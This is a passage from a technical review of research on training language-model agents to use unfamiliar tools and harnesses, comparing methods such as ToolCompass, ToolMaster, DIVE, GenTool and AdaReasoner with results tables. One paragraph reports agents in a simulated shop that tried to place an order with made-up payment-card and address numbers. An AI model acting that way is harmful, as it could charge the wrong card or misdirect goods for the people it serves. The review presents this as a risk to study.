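On the unseen-app tasks, the agent's wasted calls also fell from 12.8 to 4.1 per task, while useful calls rose from 10.5 to 12.6. In the earbuds task, the ToolCompass agent also made a couple of irrelevant calls after finding the card and address, but then placed the order.

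The rise in success after changing the representations is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the original plot. But the labels also gave the model information that ordinary GRPO lacked. Fang and colleagues checked whether this information explained the rise by using the same labels in two other ways with the smaller model.

| Training | Seen apps | Unseen apps |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.33% | 56.83% |
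| GRPO with a function classifier | 69.05% | 57.31% |
| GRPO with SupCon | 60.71% | 61.63% |
| ToolCompass | 70.63% | 64.75% |

The classifier only requires that the function can be read from the hidden state. It helped a lot with familiar apps but hardly at all with unseen ones. SupCon, which pulls calls with the same label together and pushes the others apart, raised success with unseen apps by almost 5 points. This fits the idea that transfer depends on how closely the model groups similar calls from different apps, not just on whether it represents their function.

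Other results suggest that part of the benefit is more general. With the smaller model, success rose by 12 points with familiar apps and 8 points with unseen ones. Fang and colleagues also removed three entire classes of function, including calculation, from training on FTRL. ToolCompass still raised the score on questions that needed those functions from 56.7 to 60.4, although the agent had no experience with similar tools. When they trained on FTRL and tested on AppWorld, ToolCompass solved 60.5 percent of tasks and GRPO solved 53.0 percent.

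Repeating the training with the function labels shuffled among the tools would show how much of the gain comes from grouping by function. Another good test would be to group the calls by app, which should make transfer worse if the diagnosis is right. The FTRL scores are probably too high for every method, because Fang and colleagues chose the training settings using the test questions.

### Practice in trying tools out

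*Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at whether a model favors tools that resemble those in its training. Its method, ToolMaster, first trains the model with SFT on recordings of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, trying out tools on sample inputs and then solving the task, correcting its mistakes as it goes. ToolMaster then trains the model with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting.

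For example, one question asks how many more letters one person's first name has than that of another person's sibling. The trained model first tested a tool for extracting first names. It then found the sibling, extracted the sibling's first name and counted the letters. A model trained with ToolRL, which rewards correct tool names and arguments, invented a parameter that the tools didn't have, got several errors and gave up.

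To measure the preference, Gao and colleagues used ToolHop, a set of questions that each need a chain of tools. A separate language model turned the documentation of every tool into a vector, and the researchers scored how similar each ToolHop tool was to the training tools. They then divided the tools into three groups of roughly equal size. Their examples give an idea of the scale:

| Similarity group | Tool | Tool it is compared with | Score |
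|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Extracts the first letter of a text | Returns a random word with a given beginning | 0.56 |
| Medium | Finds a person's relatives | Looks up historical figures | 0.76 |
| High | Looks up the family trees of historical figures | Looks up historical figures | 0.86 |

The researchers picked 330 questions that needed tools from all three groups. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained on correct solutions, without trials, called the high-similarity tools more often than the others. With ToolMaster's training, the same model called tools from all three groups almost equally often. It also improved more on questions that needed at least one low-similarity tool than on those that needed only high-similarity ones.

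Every question needed tools from all three groups, so usefulness alone is unlikely to explain the imbalance. But a question may need two tools from one group and one from another, and a model that fails early never reaches the tools at the end of the chain. Gao and colleagues don't report the untrained model's calls by group, so the preference may not come from this training. Common kinds of tools may just be easier for a model to use.

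Another measure does include the untrained model. It gives the share of the tools needed for a question that the model actually called.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Needed tools called, ToolHop | Correct answers, ToolHop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 16.7% |
| FTRL's own training method | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| ToolRL | 63.2% | 32.5% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| ToolMaster | 80.8% | 37.4% |

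ToolRL and FTRL's method, which both reward precise tool calls, nearly doubled the share of correct answers, but the models called slightly fewer of the needed tools than before training. Something similar happened with MatchTIR, and Gao and colleagues suspect that such rewards teach a model to be cautious and make fewer attempts. The evidence is mixed, though, because on TMDB, a set of questions about films, ToolRL raised the share of needed tools called from 72.9 to 83.7 percent.

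The trials account for part of ToolMaster's advantage. On StableToolBench, whose tasks resemble the training tasks, it succeeded 66.4 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for the model trained without trials. Fang and colleagues found much less benefit on AppWorld, where ToolMaster beat GRPO by only 0.7 points on unseen apps at both model sizes. On FTRL's unseen tools, it did worse than GRPO. This may be because, as with PAFT, RL already exposes the agent to errors.

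Trying out tools can also be dangerous. Gao and colleagues warn about tools with side effects, such as those that change data. In the earbuds task, the GRPO and ToolCompass agents both tried to place an order with made-up numbers for the payment card and address. The simulated shop rejected the numbers and returned a useful error message. If the numbers had been valid, either agent might have charged the wrong card or sent the earbuds to the wrong place.

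### A separate token for every tool

All these models can at least call an unseen tool by reading its description and writing its name. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ToolkenGPT*, used a design that rules this out. Each tool gets its own token, which the model can choose like any other word. The model's original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a vector w for each tool. The probability of calling a tool is

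P(tool) = exp(w_tool · h) / Σ_i exp(w_i · h)

where h is the model's hidden state and the sum runs over all ordinary tokens and all tools. Once the model has chosen a tool, it sees a few examples of that tool's use and fills in the arguments.

This lets a developer train a model on far more tools than would fit in a prompt. But the model chooses among tools using only the trained vectors, not the tools' descriptions, so each new tool needs its own vector, trained on examples of the tool's use. Hao and colleagues note that being able to add new tools doesn't mean the model can use them without examples. *TInR* (2026) still uses this approach, training a model on recorded reasoning in which special tokens replace the names of tools.

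Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Tools*, tested what happens without those examples. They built a set of questions with 1,836 tools, each of which looks up one kind of fact. Of these tools, 999 appeared in training and the other 837 appeared only in the test. Their method also keeps the language model fixed, but it computes each tool's vector from the tool's description, so it can produce one for a tool that was not in training. The table shows how often each method chose the right tool with LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

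| Method | Seen tools (1,707 questions) | Unseen tools (1,066 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| ToolkenGPT | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Chain-of-Tools | 35.1% | 10.4% |

ToolkenGPT scores zero on unseen tools because it has no trained vectors for them. This is the most extreme form of a preference for seen tools, and improving a tool's description could not change it. Training a new vector may not be enough either if good examples are scarce. On another benchmark, with 234 tools, ToolkenGPT chose correctly 93.4 percent of the time after training on a large set of human-made examples, but only 20.6 percent after training on a smaller set written by ChatGPT.

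Chain-of-Tools can choose unseen tools, but it still chose the wrong tool for about 955 of the 1,066 questions that needed one. It chose a seen tool instead for at most 90 percent of these questions, since some of the wrong choices may have been other unseen tools. Wu and colleagues found that ToolkenGPT's mistakes were concentrated on a small group of seen tools, unlike those of Chain-of-Tools.

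Vector length may be part of the reason. In ToolkenGPT, a tool with a long vector can get a high score on many different questions, whereas Chain-of-Tools scales all its vectors to the same length, so only their direction matters. Wu and colleagues instead credit their training, in which the method learns to distinguish tools rather than memorize them. The right tool was among the method's five highest-scoring choices for 34 percent of the questions about unseen tools, so a model that then read those five tools' descriptions could in principle choose correctly about three times as often.

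## More kinds of tools or more examples of the same tools

Developers can't train an agent on tools that don't exist yet. They can give it more practice with the tools they have, or train it on a wider range of tools in the hope that it learns to read tool descriptions. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) calls the extra practice "task scaling" and argues that it mainly helps the agent with other tasks in the same environment.

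An early experiment supports training on more kinds of tools. In *ToolAlpaca*, Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023) had language models write the documentation for more than 400 tools and simulate both the users and the tools' results. They then trained Vicuna-13B by SFT on 10, 40, 100 or 400 of these tools, keeping the number of examples the same. Accuracy on unseen tools rose from 51 percent with 10 tools to 70 percent with 400.

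GPT-4 graded the answers. The paper's main simulated test has only 100 requests for ten tools, so a few unusual tools could have affected the result. Each example involved only one tool, with about five functions, so the model got little practice in choosing between alternative tools.

### Tasks built from real tool calls

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DIVE*, made a larger comparison using real tools. They collected 169 tools for finance, 89 for medicine, 61 for biology and 50 for academic research, plus four general tools, such as web search and a code interpreter.

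To create a task, a program randomly picks a topic, 15 to 50 tools and a few example questions. Claude Sonnet 4 researches the topic with up to six tool calls and then writes a question that the results answer. It does this three times, making the question harder each time. In one medical task, the agent had 40 tools for looking up drugs and diagnoses. It had to identify a diabetes drug from clues including its class and registry code, and then calculate the difference between the drug's two tablet strengths.

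If a model writes the question first, the tools may not contain the answer. Calling the tools first avoids this problem and provides a correct answer to check attempts against.

Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then attempted the tasks, and Chen and colleagues kept 48,000 recordings that ended in a correct answer. Because the program chose the tools at random, these recordings contain 46,398 different toolsets.

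### Four domains compared with two tools

The researchers used SFT to train copies of Qwen3-8B on different sets of recordings. In one series, each set had 12,000 recordings, with tools from one, two, three or four domains, starting with finance. In the other, each set had between 12,000 and 48,000 recordings of web research with only a search tool and a page reader. The table shows success rates in percent on nine benchmarks, one of which has two parts.

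| Benchmark | Untrained | Web research, 12,000 | Web research, 48,000 | Finance, 12,000 | Four domains, 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 22.4 | 38.1 | 47.8 | 32.0 | 50.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.4 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 8.5 | 13.4 |
| BrowseComp | 1.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 6.5 | 12.2 |
| Xbench-DeepSearch | 24.0 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 31.2 | 50.1 |
| FinSearchComp, part T2 | 28.6 | 55.1 | 51.3 | 57.1 | 62.0 |
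| FinSearchComp, part T3 | 7.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 | 19.0 | 29.8 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 2.0 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| MedAgentBench | 38.4 | 22.9 | 29.7 | 38.8 | 47.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10.8 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| Toolathlon | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Average | 14.2 | 21.5 | 22.7 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

The model trained on four domains did better than the one trained on four times as many web research recordings on every test except Xbench-DeepSearch, where they tied. The last four benchmarks in the table require specialized tools, such as those for patient records or code. Web research training made the model worse on three of them. WebExplorer-8B, a search agent built on the same base model, also did poorly with specialized tools, solving 17.8 percent of the MedAgentBench tasks, compared with the base model's 38.4 percent.

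In these results, variety in the kinds of tools seems to matter more than the number of tools. The finance set had 174 tools, but its average score was about the same as that of the two web research tools. It did better with specialized tools and worse on general web research. Adding medical tools raised the average from 21.9 to 26.7, and adding biology and academic research raised it to 28.4 and 29.9, respectively. The medical tools also raised the score on GAIA, which isn't about medicine, from 32.0 to 45.5.

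The comparison with 48,000 recordings is less impressive than it looks, because every model trained for 300 steps with a batch size of 64. If each batch contained 64 recordings, each model trained on at most 300 × 64 = 19,200 of them, so a larger collection reduced repetition without adding training. The result shows that adding similar examples hardly helps when the amount of training is fixed, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from training on them for longer.

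Some of the tests are also closer to the training than the label "out-of-distribution" implies, because some of the example questions that guided the writing of the training tasks came from GAIA, BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam. This probably doesn't explain the gap between the models, since Chen and colleagues say they matched the methods for creating the two kinds of data. But it does make the absolute scores a less reliable measure of how the models would handle unfamiliar questions.

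### A wider pool or more combinations

An agent can have a different toolset for every task even if all the tools come from finance. To test whether these new combinations are enough, Chen and colleagues increased the number of recordings from 12,000 to 48,000, using either finance tools alone or tools from all four domains. Together with the earlier runs, these runs give four average scores on the same tests.

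| Tool pool | 12,000 recordings | 48,000 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 21.9 | 27.0 |
| Four domains | 29.9 | 31.8 |

Expanding the pool helped more than quadrupling the recordings, since the model trained on 12,000 recordings from four domains beat the one trained on 48,000 from finance. The benefit of a wider pool fell from 8.0 points to 4.8 when there were more recordings.

More recordings still improved the finance model by 5.1 points, but the web research model by only about one point. New combinations of tools may explain the difference, since the finance recordings kept adding toolsets while the web research recordings all had the same toolset. But the finance recordings also had more varied tasks. Training on 48,000 finance recordings that reuse a few toolsets would show how much the combinations contribute.

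### What reinforcement learning added

Chen and colleagues then applied GRPO to models trained on every combination of the four domains. They used 800 tasks for models trained on one domain and 3,200 for the model trained on all four. They kept only tasks that the model solved in one to five of eight attempts, so that each group of attempts was likely to contain both successes and failures.

RL improved the four-domain model on every test. Its score rose from 49.3 to 61.2 percent on GAIA and from 50.2 to 57.3 percent on MedAgentBench. The paper also concludes that RL amplifies the benefit of diversity, but the evidence is weak. The average gain from RL was 4.6 points with one domain, 3.5 with two, 4.4 with three and 5.6 with four. The four-domain figure comes from a single model, which also had the most RL tasks. The model trained on finance alone gained 6.5 points, more than the four-domain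 model.

### How the best mix depends on the budget

If the total number of training examples is fixed, each additional tool leaves fewer examples for the others. Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple studied this trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026). They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 64 simulated apps, such as shops and messaging services, with 10,472 functions in total. They used SFT to train 849 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on different selections of tasks.

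For the 9-billion-parameter model, training on eight apps gave the best results with 64 to 512 training tasks. With 4,096 or more tasks, training on all 64 apps was clearly best. The researchers suggest that a model with few examples learns faster if they come from a small set of tools. The pattern was similar on SimSAT, a separate dataset of simulated tasks from 50 apps. With up to 512 tasks, training on 32 apps was generally worse than training on 8 or 16, but with 1,024 tasks it was better than training on 16.

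Szot and colleagues also varied the databases behind the apps. The same request, such as buying a red mug, can come with different products and orders in the shop's database, and with more or less irrelevant data. They summarized the results in a formula:

score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

A is the number of apps, T is the number of different requests per app, S is the number of starting databases per request, and D is the amount of data in each database. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps each factor between 0 and 1, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The first factor is a ceiling that rises with variety, and the second is how close the model gets to it as T grows. A score of 0 means no improvement over the untrained model, and 1 is the best result of any model.

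The total number of tasks is A × T × S. The table shows the fitted formula's results for the 9-billion-parameter model under three ways of allocating 32,768 tasks.

| Mix | Apps | Requests per app | Databases per request | Data level | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many requests | 32 | 1,024 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Twice as many apps | 64 | 512 | 1 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Recommended | 64 | 128 | 4 | 4 | 0.83 |

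Doubling the number of apps accounts for less than half of the predicted gain. The rest comes from more varied databases with more irrelevant data. The formula also uses only the product of apps, databases and data level, so it treats the three as interchangeable. Its success is therefore stronger evidence for variety in general than for variety of tools.

Szot and colleagues trained models on the first and last mixes in the table. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the recommended mix raised success from 53.0 to 56.2 percent on AppWorld, one of the two tests used to fit the formula. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark not used in the fitting, success rose from 47.5 to 49.9 percent. The AppWorld gain was 6.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.3 for the largest. On ASTRA-Bench, a set of personal-assistant tasks, both mixes left the largest model slightly below its untrained score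 of 80.2 percent.

### Diminishing returns

Adding more environments, which are simulated services with their own tools and data, can also bring smaller and smaller gains. In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50, 75 and 85 environments, using SFT followed by RL. BFCL scores rose each time, but less from 75 to 85 than from 50 to 75. The paper describes this as diminishing returns, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so one would expect a smaller gain even if every environment were equally useful. The paper also doesn't say whether the number of training tasks stayed the same.

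*Agent-World* (2026) covers a much wider range, from no training environments to 1,978. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4 to 38.5 percent, with the largest jumps between 10 and 500 environments. The gains after that were smaller, probably because the first few hundred environments cover most of the common ways tools work.

The number of training environments can be a poor guide to how well a model will score. Qwen3-4B averaged 30.8 across four benchmarks after training on Xu and colleagues' 85 environments, 29.6 after training on another group's 191, and 25.5 after training on a third group's 526. The groups also used different tasks and training methods, so the better result can't be credited to any one difference. *WEFT* (2026) likewise concludes that adding environments isn't enough and that variety in tasks and harnesses also helps.

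### An experiment in which tasks mattered more

In *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*, Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller (2025) found little benefit from training with more tools. Their program, RandomWorld, picks the types of a tool's input and output, such as a movie title and a price, and a language model writes a name and description to match. When an agent calls the tool, RandomWorld makes up a value of the output type.

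In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by GRPO on 12,000 tasks with 556 tools, then repeated the training with a quarter of the tools, a quarter of the tasks, or both. One test used 75 unseen tools from the same program. In another, ToolQA, an agent answers questions with 12 tools, including database searches and a Python interpreter.

| Training tools | Training tasks | Unseen RandomWorld tools | ToolQA, easy | ToolQA, hard |
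|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 12,000 | 53.6% | 24.3% | 6.3% |
| 556 | 3,000 | 34.8% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| About 139 | 12,000 | 52.9% | 23.1% | 7.3% |
| About 139 | 3,000 | 29.7% | 24.6% | 5.9% |

With all 12,000 training tasks, a model trained on fewer tools solved only two fewer of the 276 test tasks with unseen tools. Cutting the number of training tasks instead led to 52 fewer being solved. Tool variety seemed to matter more when training tasks were scarce, the opposite of what Szot and colleagues found, but that difference was 14 test tasks and could be chance.

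The model trained on fewer tools did better on the hard ToolQA questions. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that training on a wide range of tools may not help on a benchmark with only 12. But the model correctly answered only about 7 more of the 730 hard questions, and about 10 fewer of the 800 easy ones. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so the experiment provides little evidence that extra tools do harm.

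Two differences between the studies could reconcile these results with Chen and colleagues'. First, RandomWorld builds all its tools from the same 73 basic types of data, so 139 of them may already include most of the variety in the full set, while adding medical tools to a finance agent brings in something new. Second, Chen and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, but Sullivan and colleagues went through each set of tasks once, so a model with a quarter of the tasks had only a quarter of the training. Longer training may therefore explain part of the large effect of task number in RandomWorld.

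### Success is not the same as choosing the better tool

All these experiments measure whether the agent completes a task or gives the right answer. A higher score could mean that the agent writes better tool calls, plans better or recovers from more errors. It doesn't show that the agent would switch from a familiar tool to a better new one. Many of the tests don't offer that choice. MedAgentBench, for instance, gives the agent tools for reading and changing patient records, but no web search it could use instead.

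The Finance Agent Benchmark would be a good test for a tool preference because it offers both a web search and a specialized search of company filings. Models trained only on web research scored 4.7 to 8.5 percent there, while the four-domain model scored 18.0 percent. The gap is consistent with the web-only models continuing to use the web search, but Chen and colleagues don't report how often each model called each tool.

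*GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) measures the choice directly. GPT-4o wrote weaker versions of existing tools. For a question about New York's best restaurants and their cuisines, a weak tool might list the restaurants but not the cuisines. Four small models were then trained by SFT on pairs of examples that share a question. In one kind of pair, the model has to answer without a tool in the first example and use a newly available, suitable tool in the second. In the other kind, it has to use the weak tool when that is the only suitable one, and the strong tool when both are available. The model also ranks the tools before calling one.

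This training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in choosing a tool from 40.5 to 90.2 percent. When trained on only one example from each pair, the model reached 60.5 percent. It also had less training data in that case, so the contrast within each pair may not account for the whole difference.

He and colleagues also report that performance fell 67 percent after training only on examples related to the test.

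| Model | Untrained | Test-related examples only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.0% | 16.3% | 86.3% |
| Phi-3.5-3B | 24.2% | 28.0% | 87.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.3% | 11.6% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.5% | 17.1% | 90.2% |

The last two columns differ by an average of 68 percentage points, a relative drop of about 79 percent compared with the full training. Three of the models ended up worse than before any training, but Phi-3.5 improved slightly.

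Memorization may explain why practice on the test's own questions hurt. Many of these examples paired a question with no suitable tool or only a weak one, so the correct response was to answer directly or call the weak tool. The test then offered a better tool for the same question, so a model that repeated its memorized response would get it wrong. Mistral's 11.6 percent is below the 17 percent expected from choosing randomly among six options, which suggests a systematic preference for the wrong ones. He and colleagues don't report which tools the models chose instead, so this remains an inference.

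The full training helped mostly by correcting such memorized choices. On questions that had appeared in training, it raised accuracy over the strongest alternative by an average of 18.4 points when the correct tool was unseen and 34.1 points when it was familiar. On new questions, the gains were only about 3 points. The models chose among tools without running them, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would keep using the better tool over a long task.

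None of these studies varies the number of training tools and then measures this kind of choice. A direct test would train one copy of a model on 10 tools and another on 400, with the same number of examples and training steps. It would then offer each copy a familiar tool and a better new one, and count how often each copy chose the new one.

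## Training with changing tool names, toolsets and harnesses

Even a developer with only a few tools can make them look different in every training example. If a tool's name changes each time, the model can't rely on the name and has to read the description instead. Lv and colleagues did this in part of their SFT data. Other developers also do it in RL, and some vary the entire harness.

### Random names in AdaReasoner

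Song, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReasoner*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can see images, to solve visual tasks with tools for things like locating objects, drawing paths and reading text. They replaced the names of tools and parameters with random strings, turning `GetWeather` into `Func_X7a2`, for instance. Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning. The tools still worked as before. A tool for locating objects might change like this:

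| | Original | Randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `Point` | `Func_X7a2` |
| Parameters | `image`, `description` | `p_k91`, `p_c3w` |
| Purpose | Point to a target object | Return the position of whatever object the text describes |

The researchers tested the models on three kinds of task. In the maze task, the model either finds a safe path across a frozen lake with holes in it or judges whether a given path is safe. In the jigsaw task, it picks the piece that fills a gap in a picture. In the web task, it looks at a screenshot of a web page and works out what to click.

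SFT used only jigsaw recordings, but RL used all three kinds of task, so the maze and web tasks were no longer new to the model after RL. The test tools did the same jobs as the training tools but had completely different definitions.

| Training | Maze | Jigsaw | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 45.7% | 67.5% |
| Fixed SFT | 29.4% | 83.5% | 41.9% |
| Randomized SFT | 30.4% | 77.9% | 42.9% |
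| Fixed RL | 30.7% | 66.1% | 67.7% |
| Fixed SFT, then fixed RL | 28.0% | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| Randomized SFT, then fixed RL | 47.3% | 90.6% | 69.1% |
| Randomized SFT, then randomized RL | 78.9% | 83.5% | 70.9% |

Randomizing SFT brought almost no benefit until RL followed. Fixed RL lowered the jigsaw score from 83.5 to 59.2 percent after fixed SFT, but raised it from 77.9 to 90.6 percent after randomized SFT. Randomizing RL as well raised the maze score by 32 points but lowered the jigsaw score by 7 points.

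The randomization was therefore necessary during SFT if the later RL was fixed. Song and colleagues didn't test fixed SFT followed by randomized RL, so we don't know whether randomizing only the RL would have been enough.

They also don't report how these models did with the original tool definitions, which would show how much of the failure on the mazes was due to the new definitions. A separate experiment suggests that much of it was. RL on the mazes alone, with no SFT and apparently no change of definitions, reached 73.2 percent, compared with 30.7 percent for fixed RL in the table. But that model was trained on only one kind of task, which may explain some of the difference.

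Lv and colleagues' RL model, by contrast, kept 94 percent of its accuracy when tools had random names. The difference may arise because Lv and colleagues rewarded mainly the final answer, whereas Song and colleagues also scored each tool call from 0 to 4, with credit for a valid tool name and correct parameter names. When tool definitions stay fixed during training, scoring calls this way directly reinforces those particular names.

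### A better tool added after training

Another experiment by Song and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a model adopts a better tool. They withheld a tool called A*, a standard algorithm that finds the shortest safe path between two points. A* is very useful for finding a path through a maze but doesn't help with judging a path someone else has drawn. Some of the models had also trained on recordings in which an agent notices and corrects its mistakes.

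| Self-correction in SFT | When A* was available | Finding a path | Judging a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Never | 44.8% | 94.2% |
| No | Test only | 62.3% | 80.0% |
| No | RL and test | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| Yes | Never | 84.3% | 99.8% |
| Yes | Test only | 55.2% | 84.6% |

When trained without self-correction, the model used the new tool, A*, right away and found more paths. But it also called A* when judging paths, where the tool was only a distraction, so its overall score rose by just 3 points.

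The model with self-correction was already good at finding paths, and adding A* lowered its success by 29 points. It called A* more often than the other model did, but only 17 percent of its calls worked, compared with 95 percent of the other model's. This is the opposite of behavioral inertia, because the agent replaced a working method with a tool it usually couldn't operate.

RL with A* in the toolset fixed both problems for the model without self-correction. Calls to A* rose to more than one per question when the model had to find a path and fell toward zero when it had to judge one. The model already made about one call to A* for every two questions before RL began, so RL had many calls to reinforce. If half of all attempts include a call, 94 percent of groups of four attempts contain at least one.

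These models were apparently trained with fixed tool definitions, so the experiment doesn't show whether randomization would have helped them use A*. Repeating it with a model trained on randomized definitions would be a simple way to find out.

### Choosing among tools by their descriptions

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTool*, tried to make the choice itself independent of tool names. As in Chain-of-Tools, the model represents each tool by a vector computed from its description. To choose a tool, the agent first writes a reason for its choice and then a special token. The software compares the vector e′ at that token with the vector e_t of each tool:

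P(tool t) = exp(−γ‖e′ − e_t‖²) / Σ_j exp(−γ‖e′ − e_j‖²)

The closer a tool's vector is to e′, the more likely the agent is to choose it, and γ controls how strongly distance matters. If γ is 1 and three tools have squared distances of 1, 2 and 4, the agent picks the closest one 71 percent of the time.

Training starts with SFT on recordings in which DeepSeek-R1 has explained each choice of tool, followed by ordinary RL. A last stage trains only the choices. The agent attempts each question eight times, and each attempt gets a score R based on the quality of its stated reasons and whether the answer was correct. Training then moves the probability of each attempt toward

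target = π_old(attempt) exp(R/β) / Z

where π_old is the policy before this stage. This has the same form as the best policy in Mu and colleagues' analysis, with β in place of τ, so the agent's earlier preferences carry over here too.

Zou and colleagues collected 1,346 tools, used 460 in training and kept the other 886 for the test. When the 8-billion-parameter agent could use only these unseen tools, its accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on two benchmarks, according to the paper. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, accuracy fell from 45.1 to 43.8 percent. On the math competition AIME24, it was 66.7 percent with the unseen tools. The paper gives both 66.7 and 68.8 percent for the full toolset, so the loss was either zero or about 2 points. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so even the larger loss could easily be chance.

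The unseen tools were probably similar to the seen ones, because all 1,346 tools belong to three broad categories: running code, searching, and processing images. An agent that has learned to choose a search engine for a factual question can also choose an unfamiliar one. The small loss shows that the unseen tools were adequate substitutes, but Zou and colleagues didn't test whether any were better.

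This test also removed the seen tools, so it couldn't show whether the agent preferred them. With the full toolset, the agent used mostly unseen tools in its successful attempts. That makes a strong preference for seen tools unlikely, but it isn't evidence of good judgment. Because 66 percent of the tools were unseen, an agent choosing at random would also have used mostly unseen tools.

In another test, the researchers gave a different model, trained in the same way, the correct tool at every step. This raised its accuracy by at most 2 points on five benchmarks compared with letting it choose. The model may already choose well, or several tools may do the job equally well.

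AutoTool also didn't vary the toolset during training, since every example offered the same 460 tools. Its ability to choose unseen tools must come from comparing descriptions. Other developers do vary the toolset. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training tasks that drew on 1,107 tools, with an average of about 62 offered per task. These figures don't measure how much the variety helped.

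### Training a coding model in several harnesses

A coding agent's harness determines much more than the names of its tools. To prevent the three kinds of overfitting that the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes, the KwaiKAT Team varied the matching parts of the harness during RL:

- **Format:** Some harnesses use structured function calls, while others use blocks of code or text between tags.
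- **History:** The model receives the full conversation, only the recent part, or a summary.
- **Control flow:** Some harnesses run a simple loop, while others include explicit planning and reflection.

One harness, mini-swe-agent, is easier to learn from because it is simple and never shortens the history. The others include Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands, which are closer to what customers use. A separate server passes messages between the model and the harness and records them for training, so the developers can use a harness without adapting its internal code.

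The team also rewrote tool names, arguments, output formats and prompts in the training data. The same programming task can appear in many forms because tests on the finished code decide whether the agent succeeded. Some tasks included faults such as missing software packages and cut-off output, so that the agent would learn to keep investigating after an error.

The report doesn't compare this model with one trained in a single harness. Its main evaluation used Claude Code, one of the training harnesses, so the scores don't measure how well the model handles an unfamiliar one. The claim that this variety prevents overfitting therefore rests on the developers' account. The report's diagnosis is plausible, but when Le and colleagues also trained a coding model in several harnesses, they saw an average gain of less than one point.

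### An altered harness for a shopping assistant

*Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) offers better evidence about varying the harness. The TaoLive team built an agent for Taobao Live, a Chinese live-shopping service, where a computer-generated host answers viewers' questions. Staff frequently change the agent's instructions and tools. Large models could adapt to these changes, but the team found them too slow for live conversation, so it trained a smaller, faster model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

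The harness also contains "skills", files of instructions that the agent loads for particular situations, such as complaints. During training, the team altered it in several ways:

- **Renaming and rewriting:** Tools and skills got new names and descriptions.
- **Masking:** Some skills, and some of the rules inside them, disappeared.
- **Distractors:** Plausible but invented skills appeared alongside the real ones, as did meaningless ones.
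- **Prompt changes:** Instructions appeared in a different order, and limits such as the maximum length of a reply changed.

The team first trained the model with SFT on recordings of a stronger model. They then trained it to match the original model on general questions, to restore abilities that SFT had damaged, and finished with RL. They ran all three stages both with the original harness alone and with a mixture of original and altered harnesses. The table gives scores out of 100.

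| Training | Original harness | Altered harness | Tool test | Instruction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 72.8 |
| SFT, original only | 89.5 | 88.2 | 82.0 | 68.2 |
| SFT, with altered harnesses | 90.0 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 77.3 |
| All stages, original only | 95.1 | 94.4 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| All stages, with altered harnesses | 94.8 | 94.6 | 84.0 | 77.6 |

The tool test used simulated conversations with unseen tools and distractors, and the instruction test used similar conversations with new instructions.

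After SFT alone, training with altered harnesses improved results on every test. After all three stages, it made almost no difference to how well the model handled an altered harness or unseen tools. The paper highlights the 6-point gap on the altered harness between its final model and ordinary SFT, but a model trained through all three stages with only the original harness closed nearly all of that gap.

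The remaining large difference was in following new instructions. Training without altered harnesses left the model 6 points worse at this than before training, while training with them left it 5 points better. One possible reason is that calling a missing tool produces an error, which the model can notice and correct, whereas ignoring an instruction often has no visible consequence.

The team also tested the models on a real revision, in which it edited the prompt and skills to make the host sound more natural. It used 500 conversations to find problems and 1,000 others to test the edits. The edits reduced errors by 52 percent for the final model and by 18 percent for the model with ordinary SFT. But the final model had also gone through two more stages of training, so training with altered harnesses may not account for the whole difference. The test didn't measure how the agent responds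 to a new tool.

Varying the harness during training lowered the score on the original harness only slightly, to 94.8 from 95.1 for the model trained only on that harness. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy on unaltered tasks was 63.8 percent after ordinary RL, 65.8 percent when about half of the training examples were altered, and 64.3 percent when all of them were. Each of these figures has a margin of error of 6.5 points, so a small loss is possible.

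### Which habits survive the variation

Varying one part of the training makes some habits fail, but others can still earn the full reward.

| What varies | Habit that stops working | Habit that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | Write `web_search` when the question asks for a fact | Call whichever tool is described as a web search |
| Wording of descriptions | Look for a memorized phrase | Call the tool with the familiar purpose |
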